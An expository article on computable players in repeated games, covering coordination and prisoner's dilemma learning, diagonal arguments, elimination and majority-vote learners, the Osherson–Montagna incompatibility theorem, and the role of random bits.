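# Learnability and cooperation among computable agents in repeated games

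## Computable players, repeated games and what counts as learning a partner

The theory of learning in repeated games studies players who play the same game repeatedly and must work out from past moves how the other behaves. When the players are programs, computability also limits what they can work out. The central question is which partners a program can learn to coordinate or cooperate with, especially when the partner is also trying to learn.

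Franco Montagna and Daniel Osherson illustrated the problem with two people who want to meet. Each day, both choose one of two times, knowing only what both chose before. If one always comes at the earlier time, the other can learn to do the same, for example by switching times after every miss. But if both follow this rule and miss each other on Monday, both switch on Tuesday and miss again, and so on forever.

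### Histories, strategies and payoffs

Game theorists call the single day's choice the stage game and the endless series of days the repeated game. A history is the record of both players' moves so far. A strategy is a rule that gives a next move after every possible history, including histories that could not occur if the player followed it. If each player has two moves, a round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4^T histories of length T, and a strategy needs a move for each. But two strategies together produce only one path of play, since each round's moves follow from the history before it. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020) define these terms formally in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*. Below, a player is a strategy, and its partner is the other player, whether or not their interests agree.

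There are two common ways to turn an endless series of payoffs into one number. The average payoff is the long-run mean per round. If the running mean never settles, the definition takes the lowest level to which it keeps returning (the limit inferior). No finite stretch of play has any effect on this number, so two people who miss each other for a thousand years and then meet every day have an average payoff as good as if they had met from the start. The discounted payoff gives later rounds less weight. With a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, and payoffs u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on, it is

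(1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

The factor 1 − δ keeps the discounted payoff on the same scale as the payoffs of a single round (Manea, 2016, *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*). Early rounds count under discounting, so a learner that eventually plays perfectly can still earn an impatient player almost nothing. If a meeting is worth 1 and a miss 0, a pair that misses a hundred times and then always meets has a discounted payoff of δ¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.37 when δ is 0.99 and nearly zero when δ is 0.9.

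A strategy is a best response to a partner if no other strategy earns more against that partner. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other.

### Two games

The meeting problem is a coordination game. In the table, one player chooses the row and the other chooses the column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
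| Late | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A single round has two equilibria in which the players are certain to meet, and both give the same payoffs. In the repeated game with average payoffs, any two players who meet in every round from some point on are in equilibrium, because neither can average more than 1.

The other game is the prisoner's dilemma. Its name comes from a story about two prisoners who must decide separately whether to confess, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also describes a version about trade. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both would rather have two caps than one. Each can give the other their cap (cooperate) or keep it (defect).

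| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R, R | S, T |
| Defect | T, S | P, P |

The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S. The worked examples below use T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In a single round, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. With these values, it gives 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Mutual defection is thus the only equilibrium of a single round, though both players would be better off if both cooperated.

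In the coordination game, players succeed whenever they match. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who always defect also match, but each earns 1 a round when they could have had 3. Requiring equilibrium does not rule this out, because two unconditional defectors are also in equilibrium in the repeated game. Two players who follow the strategy known as GRIM, which cooperates until the partner defects and then defects forever, also match, and they cooperate in every round. They are in equilibrium if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2. A GRIM player who defects against another gets 5 once and at most 1 in every later round, for a discounted payoff of at most 5(1 − δ) + δ, compared with 3 for continued cooperation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash described GRIM and noted that it was an equilibrium strategy in the indefinitely repeated game when he commented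 on a draft of the report in which Merrill Flood published the first experiment with the prisoner's dilemma.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can also gain by not matching its partner. Against a partner who always cooperates, a player who matches earns 3 a round and a player who always defects earns 5.

### Total and partial players

A player is computable if some program carries out its strategy. The usual formal model of a program is the Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite program and unlimited memory. Much of the earlier work on repeated games instead used finite automata, which have fixed, finite memory. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, point out that every strategy an automaton can play has a best response that an automaton can play, but there may be no automaton that can find that response, whereas a Turing machine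 can always find it.

Programs with unlimited memory can run for ever without producing an answer. A total player is a computable player that gives a move after every possible history. A partial player may run for ever on some histories. For example, a player could read the history as a code for some other program, run that program until it stops, and then play Early. If the other program never stops, the player never moves and the game cannot continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* lays out the standard vocabulary of computability, in which the partial computable functions include the total ones, so a player called partial may still give a move after every history.

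### Four standards of success

Researchers have meant at least four different things by learning a partner.

The simplest criterion for learning a partner is matching, which means that from some round on, the two players make the same move in every round. The criterion sets no limit on how long this takes, and neither player has to know that it has happened. Two players who always choose Early meet it without having learned anything.

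Another standard is prediction, where from some round on the player correctly forecasts each of the partner's moves. In the coordination game this is close to matching, because a player with a correct forecast can play the forecast move, and a player who always matches can use its own move as the forecast. The two standards differ in the prisoner's dilemma, where an unconditional cooperator is easy to predict, but a player interested only in its own payoff does better by defecting than by matching it.

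A more demanding standard is to find a program that computes the partner's strategy. It need not be the partner's own program, since every strategy has infinitely many programs that differ only in steps that don't affect the result. This standard goes beyond prediction because the program must also be right about histories that never occur. For example, if a player cooperates in every round, GRIM and an unconditional cooperator will both cooperate forever. The player predicts either partner without error but never finds out which one it has met.

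The remaining standard is payoff, which requires the player to earn as much as the best available reply to that partner would. The difference between GRIM and the unconditional cooperator matters here because, with average payoffs, the best reply to the unconditional cooperator is to defect, for 5 a round, while the best reply to GRIM is to cooperate, for 3. A player who never defects therefore earns 2 a round less than it could against the unconditional cooperator. A single defection would reveal which partner it has, but if that partner is GRIM, the player can then earn at most 1 a round for the rest of the game. No player, computable or not, can therefore be sure of the best payoff against both.

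A player can also earn the most possible without predicting any of its partner's moves. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, if the partner follows a fixed sequence of moves that does not depend on what the player does, defecting in every round is a best response, however complicated the sequence is.

A player that knows its partner's exact program may still be unable to secure the best payoff. Dargaj and Simonsen studied computable strategies that have a best response but no computable one. For average payoffs, they showed that a game contains such strategies exactly when the player's highest payoff anywhere in the table is larger than the payoff it can get by replying well to the partner's most damaging move. If the two payoffs are equal, every computable partner has a computable best response. They are equal in the coordination game, since the player can match whichever time the partner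 picks and get 1. The best response is to compute the partner's next move and copy it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the highest payoff is 5 and the payoff against a defecting partner is at most 1, so the game does contain such strategies. The coordination game is therefore difficult for programs only because the player does not know which partner it has.

Some of the apparent disagreement among later results comes from these differences. Theorems about which sets of partners a single program can learn require matching, work on regret compares payoffs with what other strategies would have earned, and work on players with prior beliefs usually starts from prediction. A positive result under one standard can be consistent with a negative result under another, even for the same set of players.

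### The diagonal argument

A short argument shows a limit on every total player. For any total player L (for "learner"), we can write a second program, a contrarian made for L. After any history, the contrarian swaps the two players' columns in the record to get the history from L's side, runs L on it, and plays the move that L does not choose. Because L is total, this run always ends, so the contrarian is also a total player.

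When L and the contrarian play the coordination game, the contrarian's first move is the opposite of L's opening move. In every later round, both players work from the same record, so the contrarian computes L's move exactly and makes the other one. They therefore fail to match in every round. Since L could be any total player, no total player matches all total players.

Suppose L plays Early on the first day and then repeats whatever its partner did the day before. The contrarian opens with Late. On the second day L copies that and plays Late, while the contrarian plays Early. On the third day L plays Early and the contrarian plays Late, so L is always one day behind. The contrarian is an ordinary program that contains L's code and needs little more time than L to choose a move.

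A player with the contrarian's code built in can match it by running that code every day and turning up at the same time. So for each total partner there is a total player that matches it, but no single total player matches them all. L's program has to be fixed before L meets its partner, and for any such program there is a total player that always does the opposite.

The same construction defeats any total program that tries to predict all total players, since a partner can run the predictor and make a move it did not predict. But the construction does not necessarily give L a low payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. If L always defects, its contrarian always cooperates, and L receives 5 a round. The construction also depends on L being deterministic, because the contrarian has to compute L's move. Case, Jain, Montagna and colleagues (2003) showed in *On Learning to Coordinate* that even a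 bounded number of random bits lets a program learn to coordinate in cases where deterministic programs cannot.

A small change to the argument shows that no program can list exactly the total players. Suppose one could, and call the players on its list p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on. Let D be the player that, after a history of length n, finds pₙ on the list, runs it on that history and plays the opposite move. Every player on the list is total, so D always gets an answer and is total too. But D differs from pₙ after every history of length n, so D is not on the list, which contradicts the assumption that the list contains every total player.

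A program can, by contrast, list all the partial players by going through every possible program in order. D is then on the list, say as p₇. After a history of length seven, D must run itself on that same history before it can answer, so it never answers. D is therefore a partial player, undefined on that history, and the list is complete without contradiction. No program can decide in general which programs are total, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, so no program can turn this list into a list of the total players by striking out the rest. A program can still list many smaller sets of total players. One is the set of primitive recursive players, which, roughly speaking, use only loops whose length is settled before they begin. The primitive recursive functions include nearly every function in ordinary mathematics outside logic and computability theory.

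The contrarian contains the code of L but does not use its own. Several later constructions need players that use their own code, and they rely on the recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. The theorem lets a program obtain its own code and use it in any computation, as if the programming language had an instruction for this. Hadzilacos (2025), in *Recursion Theorem*, calls this instruction "GetSelf". A player can therefore examine how a given learner would respond to it and choose its moves accordingly.

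## Learning to match a set of partners by elimination

In *Learning to coordinate; a recursion theoretic perspective*, Osherson and Montagna (2000) say that one player learns another if their choices match in every round from some point on. This definition is symmetric, so if p learns q, then q also learns p. A player who always chooses Early therefore learns every partner that settles on Early, even if the partner did all the adjusting.

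Every total player learns its own copy. Both copies start with an empty record, so they make the same first move. The record is then the same from both sides, so their second moves also agree, and so on. A partial player may fail to do so, because the two copies can reach a history on which the program never produces a move.

Coordination is not transitive, so two programs that each coordinate with a third may still fail to coordinate with each other. Osherson and Montagna give the example of a player that repeats its partner's first move forever. It learns to match a player who always chooses Early and one who always chooses Late, but those two never match each other.

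A set of players is learnable if a single computable player learns every member. The contrarian argument shows that no total player learns all total players, so a learner can learn only a smaller set.

### Working through a list

Suppose that a program can list the total players in some set as p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on. A learner can start by guessing that its partner is p₀ and play the move that p₀ would make in the partner's place. After each mismatch it moves on to the next player on the list. The number of the current guess is then simply the number of mismatches so far. If m(h) is the number of mismatches in the history h, and h* is the same history with the two players' columns swapped, the learner is

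L(h) = p_{m(h)}(h*).

If the list is finite and runs out, L stays with the last player on it.

L learns every player on the list. Suppose its partner is p_k. Each mismatch moves L's guess forward one place, so either the mismatches stop before the guess reaches p_k, and L matches its partner from then on, or the guess reaches p_k. Once it does, L computes exactly the move its partner is about to make, so it never mismatches again. L therefore makes at most k mismatches. It is also total, because in each round it runs only one listed player, and every listed player is total.

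L may settle on a program that differs from its partner after histories that never occur. The proof limits the number of mismatches but not when they happen, so a wrong guess might agree with the partner for a million rounds before the first mismatch. Under discounting, mismatches lower L's payoff most if they all come first, so L's payoff against p_k in the coordination game is at least δᵏ.

L could avoid some mismatches by skipping listed players that made a wrong prediction in an earlier round. But if the list is infinite and the partner is not on it, the record may rule out every listed player. L would then search forever for one that still fits, so it would no longer be total.

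Because the primitive recursive players can be listed, one total player learns them all. That player cannot be primitive recursive, because its contrarian, which adds only a few simple steps to the player's own program, would be primitive recursive too. The same is true of players that choose each move within a time limit polynomial in the length of the history. A program can list them by pairing every program with every polynomial limit and having the resulting player play Early whenever time runs out. But the contrarian for such a player also keeps to a polynomial limit, so none of them learns all the others. In general, if a set contains a contrarian for each of its members, no member learns the whole set.

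### Eight players that remember one move

The set of players that remember only their partner's last move is small enough to check by hand. Each player has an opening move, a reply to Early and a reply to Late. Each of these can be Early or Late, so there are 2³ = 8 players. The table groups them by their replies, so each row stands for two players, one that opens with Early and one that opens with Late.

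| Type | Reply to Early | Reply to Late | Which of the eight it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early type | Early | Early | both Early types and both copiers |
| Late type | Late | Late | both Late types and both copiers |
| Copier | Early | Late | all Early and Late types, and its own copy |
| Reverser | Late | Early | only its own copy |

Elimination on a list of eight makes at most seven mismatches, and with an unlucky order it makes all seven. Here the partner is the last one on the list, the copier that opens with Early.

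| Round | Learner's guess | Learner's move | Partner's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copier, opens Late | Late | Early |
| 2 | Early type, opens Early | Early | Late |
| 3 | Late type, opens Early | Late | Early |
| 4 | Early type, opens Late | Early | Late |
| 5 | Late type, opens Late | Late | Early |
| 6 | Reverser, opens Early | Early | Late |
| 7 | Reverser, opens Late | Late | Early |
| 8 | Copier, opens Early | Late | Late |

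A learner can do better by taking a majority vote. It keeps every player that fits the record so far, predicts each one's next move, and plays the more common move, or Early if there is a tie. Each mismatch rules out at least half of the remaining players, so the eight shrink to at most four, then two, then one, and the learner makes at most three mismatches. Against the partner in the table it makes none, because both players choose Early in every round. It never finds out whether its partner is a copier or always plays Early, but it doesn't need to know this to match. The player who always chooses Late causes three mismatches, in the first, second and fourth rounds.

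No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than three mismatches. For any learner, we can pick a partner whose opening move is wrong and whose reply to the learner's first move is also wrong. If the learner's second move differs from its first, we can still choose the partner's reply to this new move, and so cause a third mismatch. If the learner repeats its first move, the partner keeps replying with the other move. The learner must eventually switch to that move to match, and we can then choose the partner's reply to it to cause the third mismatch.

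On this set, elimination also makes at most three mismatches if it skips players already ruled out, because each mismatch reveals one of the partner's three choices. The majority vote has an advantage on some other sets. Suppose one player always comes Early, and seven others each come Late only once, on different days of the first week. If the player who always comes Early is last on the list, elimination can mismatch with that player on all seven days, even with skipping. The majority vote makes at most one mismatch against any of the eight.

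The vote also works on an infinite list if the learner divides the list into groups of 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. The learner takes votes within one group until every member has made a wrong prediction since the learner reached that group, then moves to the next. If the partner is the thousandth player on the list, this learner makes at most 35 mismatches, while simple elimination can make 999.

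Majority voting is also used to combine forecasts, often in a version that gives less weight to forecasters who make mistakes instead of dropping them. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* points out that this version would get the same data from its environment if its output were replaced with random bits. That is not true in a repeated game, where the partner can react to the learner's moves. The limit of three mismatches still holds, since each mismatch rules out at least half of the remaining players regardless of earlier moves.

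None of the eight players learns all eight. If one copier opens with Early and another with Late, each then plays the other's last move, so they swap times every day and never meet. They are the two people in the original meeting problem who switch after every miss, and only something like a coin toss could break the pattern. The Early types never learn the Late types, and two reversers with different opening moves also never meet.

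The same limit holds for players that remember their partner's last k moves, for any k. Such a player and its contrarian make opposite moves in every round, so the contrarian can work out its own last k moves by reversing its partner's. The partner's next move depends only on those moves, so the contrarian also needs to remember only k moves, and no player with this memory learns all the others. There are 2^(2^(k+1) − 1) such players, which is 128 for k = 2 and 32,768 for k = 3. A player that uses a majority vote learns them all with at most 2^(k+1) − 1 mismatches, or 7 for k = 2 and 15 for k = 3, but it has to remember more than the last k moves.

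Limited memory can be an obstacle even when there is nothing to learn. *On the Complexity of Coordination* studies how large a finite automaton must be to match a known sequence of n moves with few mismatches. For almost any sequence, some automaton with m states can match nearly all of it if m ln m is at least Cn, where C is a constant. With two possible moves, any C above about 3.77 is enough. Neyman showed in 1997 that when m ln m is very small compared with n, for almost every sequence, no automaton with m states can match noticeably more than the half expected by chance.

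### A set that only a partial player can learn

All the learners so far have been total, but some learnable sets cannot be learned by any total player. To describe one, write 1 for Late and 0 for Early, and number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on. For each program e that is a total player, let the player qₑ play 1 for its first e moves and then 0 once. From then on, qₑ computes what program e would play in its partner's place and plays the opposite. The set S consists of these players qₑ. Each is total because program e always gives an answer.

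No total player learns all of S, because every total player is some program e, and S contains a player qₑ that contradicts e in every round after the announcement.

A partial player can learn every member of S with only one mismatch. It plays 1 until its partner plays 0, then counts the 1s to find e. In each later round, it runs program e on its own record and plays the opposite of the program's output. This is how qₑ chooses its moves, so the two match from then on. If the partner is in S, program e is total, so the run always ends.

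The learner is not total, because a partner outside S could announce a program that never stops. Such a partner could also announce the learner's own number, and the learner would then get stuck running itself, like the player D in the diagonal argument.

If the learner played Early whenever program e exceeded a fixed time limit, it would be total, but it would fail to learn some member of S, since no total player learns them all. No program can list a set of total players that includes all of S, because elimination would then give a total learner for S. The learner succeeds on S only because it is allowed to run forever with some partners outside S. This matters when sets are combined, because two learnable sets do not always form a learnable set together, even though two lists can always be merged by taking players from each in turn.

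### No total player learns strictly more than another

A player's competence is the set of total players that it learns. Osherson and Montagna proved that no total player's competence strictly includes another total player's, so replacing one total player with another cannot add partners to the competence without losing others.

Suppose L and M are total players with different competences. They must behave differently against some partner, because otherwise they would match every partner in the same rounds. Let t be the first round in which their moves against this partner differ. Both games have the same history before round t, so a new partner can repeat the old partner's moves in the first t − 1 rounds, play anything in round t, and see which of the two moves the player makes.

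If the move in round t is L's, the new partner computes L's next move in every later round and plays the same. If the move is M's, the partner computes M's next move in every later round and plays the opposite. The partner needs only the code of L and M and the finite record up to round t, so it is a total player. L learns this partner and M does not. Exchanging L and M gives another partner that M learns and L does not. So two total players either have the same competence or each learns a partner that the other does not.

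For example, the majority-vote learner learns all eight players above, while the player who always chooses Early learns only four. But the player who always chooses Early also learns a partner that the majority-vote learner does not. This partner comes Late on the first three days. If it sees Early on the third day, it comes Early from then on. If it sees Late, it chooses the opposite of the majority-vote learner's move every day after that. The majority-vote learner fails because the partner's first two moves lead it to choose Late on the third day.

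The theorem is about complete competences, so a particular list can still be extended. A program can add a total player to the front of the list, and the new elimination learner will learn that player as well as the old ones. But it will no longer learn some partner outside the list that the old learner learned. The theorem fails for partial players, since a program that never makes a move learns nobody.

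*On Learning to Coordinate* went further and proved that the competences of any two total players are isomorphic, meaning they are the same up to a translation of the partners. It also gives a fully computable version, which works on the partners' programs.

One such translation turns a partner q of L into a partner q′ of M. In each round, q′ checks whether each past move by either player was the one M would have made at that point. It then builds a second record in which each move agrees with L's choice if the corresponding move in the first record agrees with M's, and differs from it otherwise. It runs q on this second record. If q makes the move L would make, q′ makes the move M would make; otherwise q′ makes the opposite of M's move. When M plays q′, the second record is that of the game between L and q, so M matches q′ in the same rounds in which L matches q. The same procedure with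 L and M exchanged turns q′ back into q.

For instance, let L be the player who always chooses Early, and let M be a learner for all the primitive recursive players. A partner that chooses Late for a hundred days and then always Early corresponds to one that makes the opposite choice to M for a hundred days and then always matches it. In this sense, L has as many partners as M, even though L never adjusts to anyone. Whether one total player is a better learner than another therefore depends on which partners it is likely to meet.

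### Every total learner as an elimination learner

*On Learning to Coordinate* also gives a normal form, a standard way to describe all the sets that total players can learn. It is based on enumeration, or working through a list.

A short construction shows why such a simple method can be so general. For any total player L, list the partners q₀, q₁, q₂ and so on, where the binary digits of j, read from right to left, determine how qⱼ plays in successive rounds. If the digit for a round is 1, qⱼ makes the opposite of L's move, and if it is 0, qⱼ makes the same move. Once the digits run out, qⱼ always matches L. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so q₅ makes the opposite move in the first and third rounds and matches L in all others. L learns every partner on this list because each j has finitely many digits.

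The elimination learner that always guesses the first player on this list that fits the record is the same player as L. Its search always ends, because each record has at least one player on the list that fits it. Several players may fit, but the one with the lowest number will have no further mismatches, so it will play L's move in the next round. The elimination learner therefore plays L's move too, and this holds after every history.

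Every total player L is an elimination learner for some list, even if its program contains nothing like a list. To be learned, a partner only has to behave in its game with L as some listed player would, whether or not the partner is on the list.

A learner that actually worked this way could be very slow. After thirty mismatches in a row, the first number that fits is 2³⁰ − 1, so a search from the start of the list would try more than a billion players, even if L plays Early every time. For this list, a programmer could avoid the search by calculating the number from the record. *On Learning to Coordinate* shows that the complexity of its own normal form can be infeasible compared with that of the original player. The paper therefore offers the normal form only for insight, not as a way to build learners.

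### What a few random bits add

*On Learning to Coordinate* was first presented in 2003 and published in a journal in October 2005. It is also the source of the earlier result that a bounded number of random bits lets a program learn more than deterministic programs can.

For example, suppose the random player tosses a coin k times, for some fixed k, plays Early or Late according to each toss, and then plays Early forever.

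For each program e, there is a partner rₑ that plays Early in the first k rounds. Let u be the sequence of moves e makes in those rounds. If the opponent's first k moves are u, rₑ continues with a fixed sequence of moves, each the opposite of e's move in the same round. Otherwise, rₑ plays Early forever.

Program e may be partial, so it could stop producing moves. If it does, it has already failed, and rₑ can play Early in every remaining round. If program e does not get through the first k rounds, rₑ can always play Early. No program can tell in general which case applies, but in each case there is a total player that does what rₑ has to do.

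No deterministic program, total or partial, learns all these partners, because program e never learns rₑ. With k = 0, the same construction shows that not even a partial player can learn all total players.

The random player fails against rₑ only if its coin tosses produce u, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Otherwise both players choose Early in every round after the first k. So the random player learns each partner with probability at least 1/2 using one random bit, and at least 1023/1024 using ten. Because the partners are fixed before the coins are tossed, a partner may contain the random player's code but not the results of the tosses.

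Randomness helps less when a program only has to learn a function from data. If a random learner succeeds more than half the time on every function in a set, a deterministic program can learn them all by simulating the random learner's responses to the same data under different coin tosses and combining the answers. A program in a repeated game can run the same kind of simulation, but it can make only one move per round, and the partner reacts to that move. In the example, program e cannot take back its first k moves, and a partner that has seen them will contradict it from then on.

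A related approach uses a team of deterministic players and requires only that some of them succeed. In the example above, the 2ᵏ possible results of the coin tosses give a team of 2ᵏ deterministic players, and at most one of them fails against any given rₑ. Teams and random learners are closely equivalent in function learning, but *On Learning to Coordinate* proves that this equivalence does not hold for coordination.

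## Learnable sets of players that cannot be combined

Two sets of total players that programs can list are always learnable together, but learnable sets that no program can list may not be. In a 1999 *Synthese* paper, Osherson and Montagna proved that there are two infinite sets of total players, A and B, such that any two members of the same set learn each other, yet a player that learns all of A learns nobody in B, and vice versa.

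Both sets are learnable, since every member of A learns all of A and every member of B learns all of B. But any player that matches even one member of B must fail with at least one member of A.

### Building the two sets

Each player in A has one other player as its target. It settles permanently on Early unless its partner behaves exactly like the target, in which case it keeps mismatching. B is the same with Early and Late swapped.

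The targets have to include every player that could learn a member of B. A member of B ends up playing Late forever, except against its own target, which never matches it for long. So if a player p learns a member of B, both play Late in every round from some point on. Let σ be the record of their game up to that point. After σ, p plays Late for as long as its partner does. We say that a player with such a record can settle on Late. This property depends only on p, so we can define A without first defining B.

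Let p₀, p₁, p₂, … be all the total players that can settle on Late, and for each j let σⱼ be a record showing that pⱼ can do so. Let aⱼ be the player in A whose target is pⱼ. This player follows three rules.

1. Up to some round Nⱼ, it makes the moves that pⱼ's partner makes in σⱼ, and then plays Late.
2. After round Nⱼ, it computes pⱼ's next move in every round and plays the opposite.
3. If its partner ever makes a move that pⱼ would not have made, it abandons rules 1 and 2. In the next j rounds it plays the opposite of what p₀, p₁ and so on up to pⱼ₋₁ would play in its place, one target per round. Then it plays Early forever.

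The target pⱼ never learns aⱼ, because the third rule never applies and the two make opposite moves in every round after Nⱼ.

Any two members of A learn each other. Take aᵢ and aⱼ with i < j. Under its first rule, aⱼ makes the moves in σⱼ and then plays Late. If it did this forever, aᵢ would play Early at some point after σⱼ. If aᵢ had abandoned its plan, it would end up playing Early anyway. Otherwise, it would play the opposite of its partner's moves from round Nᵢ on, and those moves would all be Late after σⱼ. The target pⱼ would have played Late there, so aⱼ can tell from this move that its partner is not pⱼ. Only finitely many players come before aⱼ, so we can choose Nⱼ large enough for aⱼ to notice the difference with each of them before its second rule begins.

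Once aⱼ has abandoned its plan, one of its next j moves differs from the move pᵢ would make. If aᵢ has not yet abandoned its own plan, it does so now, and both end up playing Early forever.

For example, suppose the first target is the copier that opens with Late and the second is the player that always chooses Late. Both play Late from the start if their partner does, so σ₀ and σ₁ can be empty. Let N₀ be 0 and N₁ be 1. Against the copier, a₀ alternates between Early and Late, and the copier repeats each choice a day later. When a₀ meets a₁, they settle within three days.

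| Day | a₀ | a₁ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early | Late | a₁ finds that its partner does not always choose Late |
| 2 | Late | Late | The copier would have chosen Early, so a₀ finds that its partner is not the copier |
| 3 onwards | Early | Early | Both have settled |

A player that learns some member of B can settle on Late, so it is one of the targets, say pⱼ, and does not learn aⱼ. This proves half of the theorem, and the other half follows by exchanging Early and Late.

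A member of A and a member of B eventually miss each other every day. Either one behaves like the other's target, so the other keeps mismatching it, or one settles on Early and the other on Late. Two people who each tossed a coin every morning would meet on about half the days.

No program can list the targets together with their records. Such a program could also list A, and we could put a member of B at the front of the list. An elimination learner using this list would learn all of A and that member of B, which the theorem rules out. Each aⱼ is still an ordinary program, because it needs only the code of finitely many targets, one finite record and the number Nⱼ.

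Osherson and Montagna's printed proof treats the targets as total, although a partial player can also learn a member of B. The construction above extends to partial targets. To play against pⱼ, aⱼ needs to run pⱼ only on the records that their game would produce. If pⱼ answers on all of these, aⱼ can always compute its next move. If pⱼ runs forever on one of them, pⱼ has already failed against aⱼ, and we can write aⱼ so that it abandons its plan in that round. The moves against earlier targets in the third rule need the same treatment. As with the partners rₑ in the previous section, a suitable total player exists in every case.

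### What the two societies model

We can think of A and B as two societies playing the coordination game, in which nobody has conflicting interests. The societies are incompatible because one's convention leads to Early and the other's to Late.

The theorem depends on the special treatment of targets, not only on a difference in conventions. If everyone in A settled on Early and everyone in B on Late, whatever their partners did, a copier would learn them all. Instead, for every visitor who could fit in with someone in B, some member of A responds to exactly that visitor's behaviour by missing them forever. This lowers the member's own payoff as much as the visitor's, so a player trying to earn a high payoff would have no reason to do it.

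The theorem shows that such societies are possible, but it gives no reason to think they are common, because each of its players is specially constructed with its target's code built in. It is an empirical question whether the conventions that arise among trained agents have a similar structure.

The problem also arises with fast, ordinary programs. Suppose we use as targets only players that choose each move within a time limit polynomial in the length of the history. Each aⱼ then runs only finitely many such programs, so it keeps to a polynomial limit too. The same proof gives two smaller societies of fast players, and a fast visitor that learns everyone in one learns nobody in the other. A slower visitor, with more computing time than its hosts, can learn everyone in both by elimination.

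A visitor that can toss coins can avoid the incompatibility between A and B much more easily. Suppose it chooses its first k moves by coin toss and then copies its partner's last move. The tosses have 2ᵏ possible results. For any two of them, the record is the same until the first round in which they lead to different moves. The partner's target makes only one move after that record, so at most one result can make the visitor behave like the target forever. In all other cases the partner settles on its society's usual time, and the visitor copies it. With ten tosses, the visitor learns each member of A and each member of B with probability at least 1023/1024. This is another case of the advantage of random bits that *On Learning to Coordinate* established. The incompatibility therefore holds only for deterministic visitors.

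### Blind players

Much of the difficulty so far comes from partners that react. Osherson and Montagna also considered blind players, which ignore their partner. A deterministic player can work out its own past moves from its partner's, so we can write it as a rule that depends only on the partner's past moves. A blind player ignores those moves, so it plays a fixed sequence. For example, someone who comes Early on weekdays and Late at weekends, whatever anyone else does, is blind.

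Learning a blind player means predicting a computable sequence of 0s and 1s, where 0 again stands for Early and 1 for Late. This is an old problem in inductive inference, the theory of how programs can learn rules from examples. *Learning Recursive Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys four decades of work on it.

A total player can learn a set of blind players exactly when some program can list a set of total blind players that includes them all. If such a program exists, a total player can learn the set by elimination. Conversely, suppose a total player L learns the set. The normal form gives a list q₀, q₁, q₂ and so on of players that match L after finitely many rounds. Each of them plays a fixed sequence against L, and these sequences include that of every blind player L learns.

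Zeugmann and Zilles also present a version by Barzdin and Freivalds in terms of running time. A total player can learn the set exactly when there is one computable time limit for all its members, and each member has a program that keeps to that limit in all but finitely many rounds. The limit may grow as fast as any computable function.

For any two total players, a third learns every blind player that either of them learns, because programs can merge lists. The same is true of an infinite series of total players, as long as a program can list them.

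Therefore, if two learnable sets of blind players cannot be combined, at least one of them can be learned only by partial players. Let X contain the blind players that play 0 from some point on. The player that always chooses Early learns them all. Let Y contain the blind players that describe themselves. Each member of Y opens with e 1s followed by a 0, where e is the number of a program that computes its whole sequence, including this opening. A partial player can learn every member of Y with a single mismatch, much as one learned the set S in the previous section, except that once it knows e, it plays the moves that program e gives instead of their opposites.

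No computable player, total or partial, learns every member of both X and Y. Suppose M did. Any finite sequence of moves could come from a member of X that plays 0 from then on, so M must produce a move after every such sequence. By the recursion theorem, we can write a blind player that uses its own number e. It plays 1 e times, then 0, and after that it plays the opposite of the move M would make against the same sequence. Since M always produces a move, so does the new player, and it is therefore a member of Y. But M mismatches it in every round after the opening, so M does not learn it.

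This adapts the non-union theorem that Lenore and Manuel Blum published in 1975. In their setting, the learner sees the values of a function one by one and must eventually settle on a correct program for it. Barzdin showed that the union cannot be learned even if the learner may switch forever between different correct programs.

Some ways around the theorem for functions don't work in a game. A learner of functions can alternate between the guesses of a learner for X and a learner for Y, so that half its guesses are right. Each guess is a program, which the learner can write down without running. A player in a game has to produce a move, so it would have to run the program. The proof above shows that any deterministic player that never gets stuck with a member of X misses some member of Y in every round after the opening, so it can't be right even half the time.

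Another option is to use a team of learners. Zeugmann and Zilles give the example of exploring a planet whose dynamics might fit any of several models. If no single robot can learn the parameters of all the models, we can send several robots and rely on the one that succeeds. A team of two players is enough for X and Y. A single player can also toss a coin to decide which of these two players to imitate, and so learn each partner with probability at least 1/2.

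More coin tosses help much less here than with the two societies. Suppose a player tosses k coins and learns every member of X and Y with probability at least p. The possible results of the tosses give 2ᵏ deterministic players. After any opening, at least a fraction p of these must produce a move, because the partner might be in X. Some member of Y runs them all side by side, waits until that fraction has answered, and plays the opposite of the more common answer. At least a fraction p/2 of the deterministic players then miss it in each round after the opening, so at most 1 − p/2 of them can learn it. So p is at most 1 − p/2, and therefore at most 2/3, however large k is. The bound is stricter than in the two societies because this member of Y plays against all the results of the tosses at once, while each host there has a single deterministic target, which random moves can easily avoid.

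### Improving a player's record with blind partners

No total player's competence strictly includes another's, but Osherson and Montagna showed that competence with blind players can always be improved.

Take any computable player M. By the non-union theorem, there is some total blind player q that M does not learn. Let N be a player that makes q's moves until the first mismatch, and from then on plays as M would after the same moves by the partner. N learns q. Any other blind partner eventually mismatches N, and N then plays as M would. Since a blind partner makes the same moves against N as against M, N learns every such partner that M learns.

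The last step fails with a partner that reacts, because the partner has seen N's opening moves instead of M's and may never match anyone who opened that way. If so, N gains q but loses this partner.

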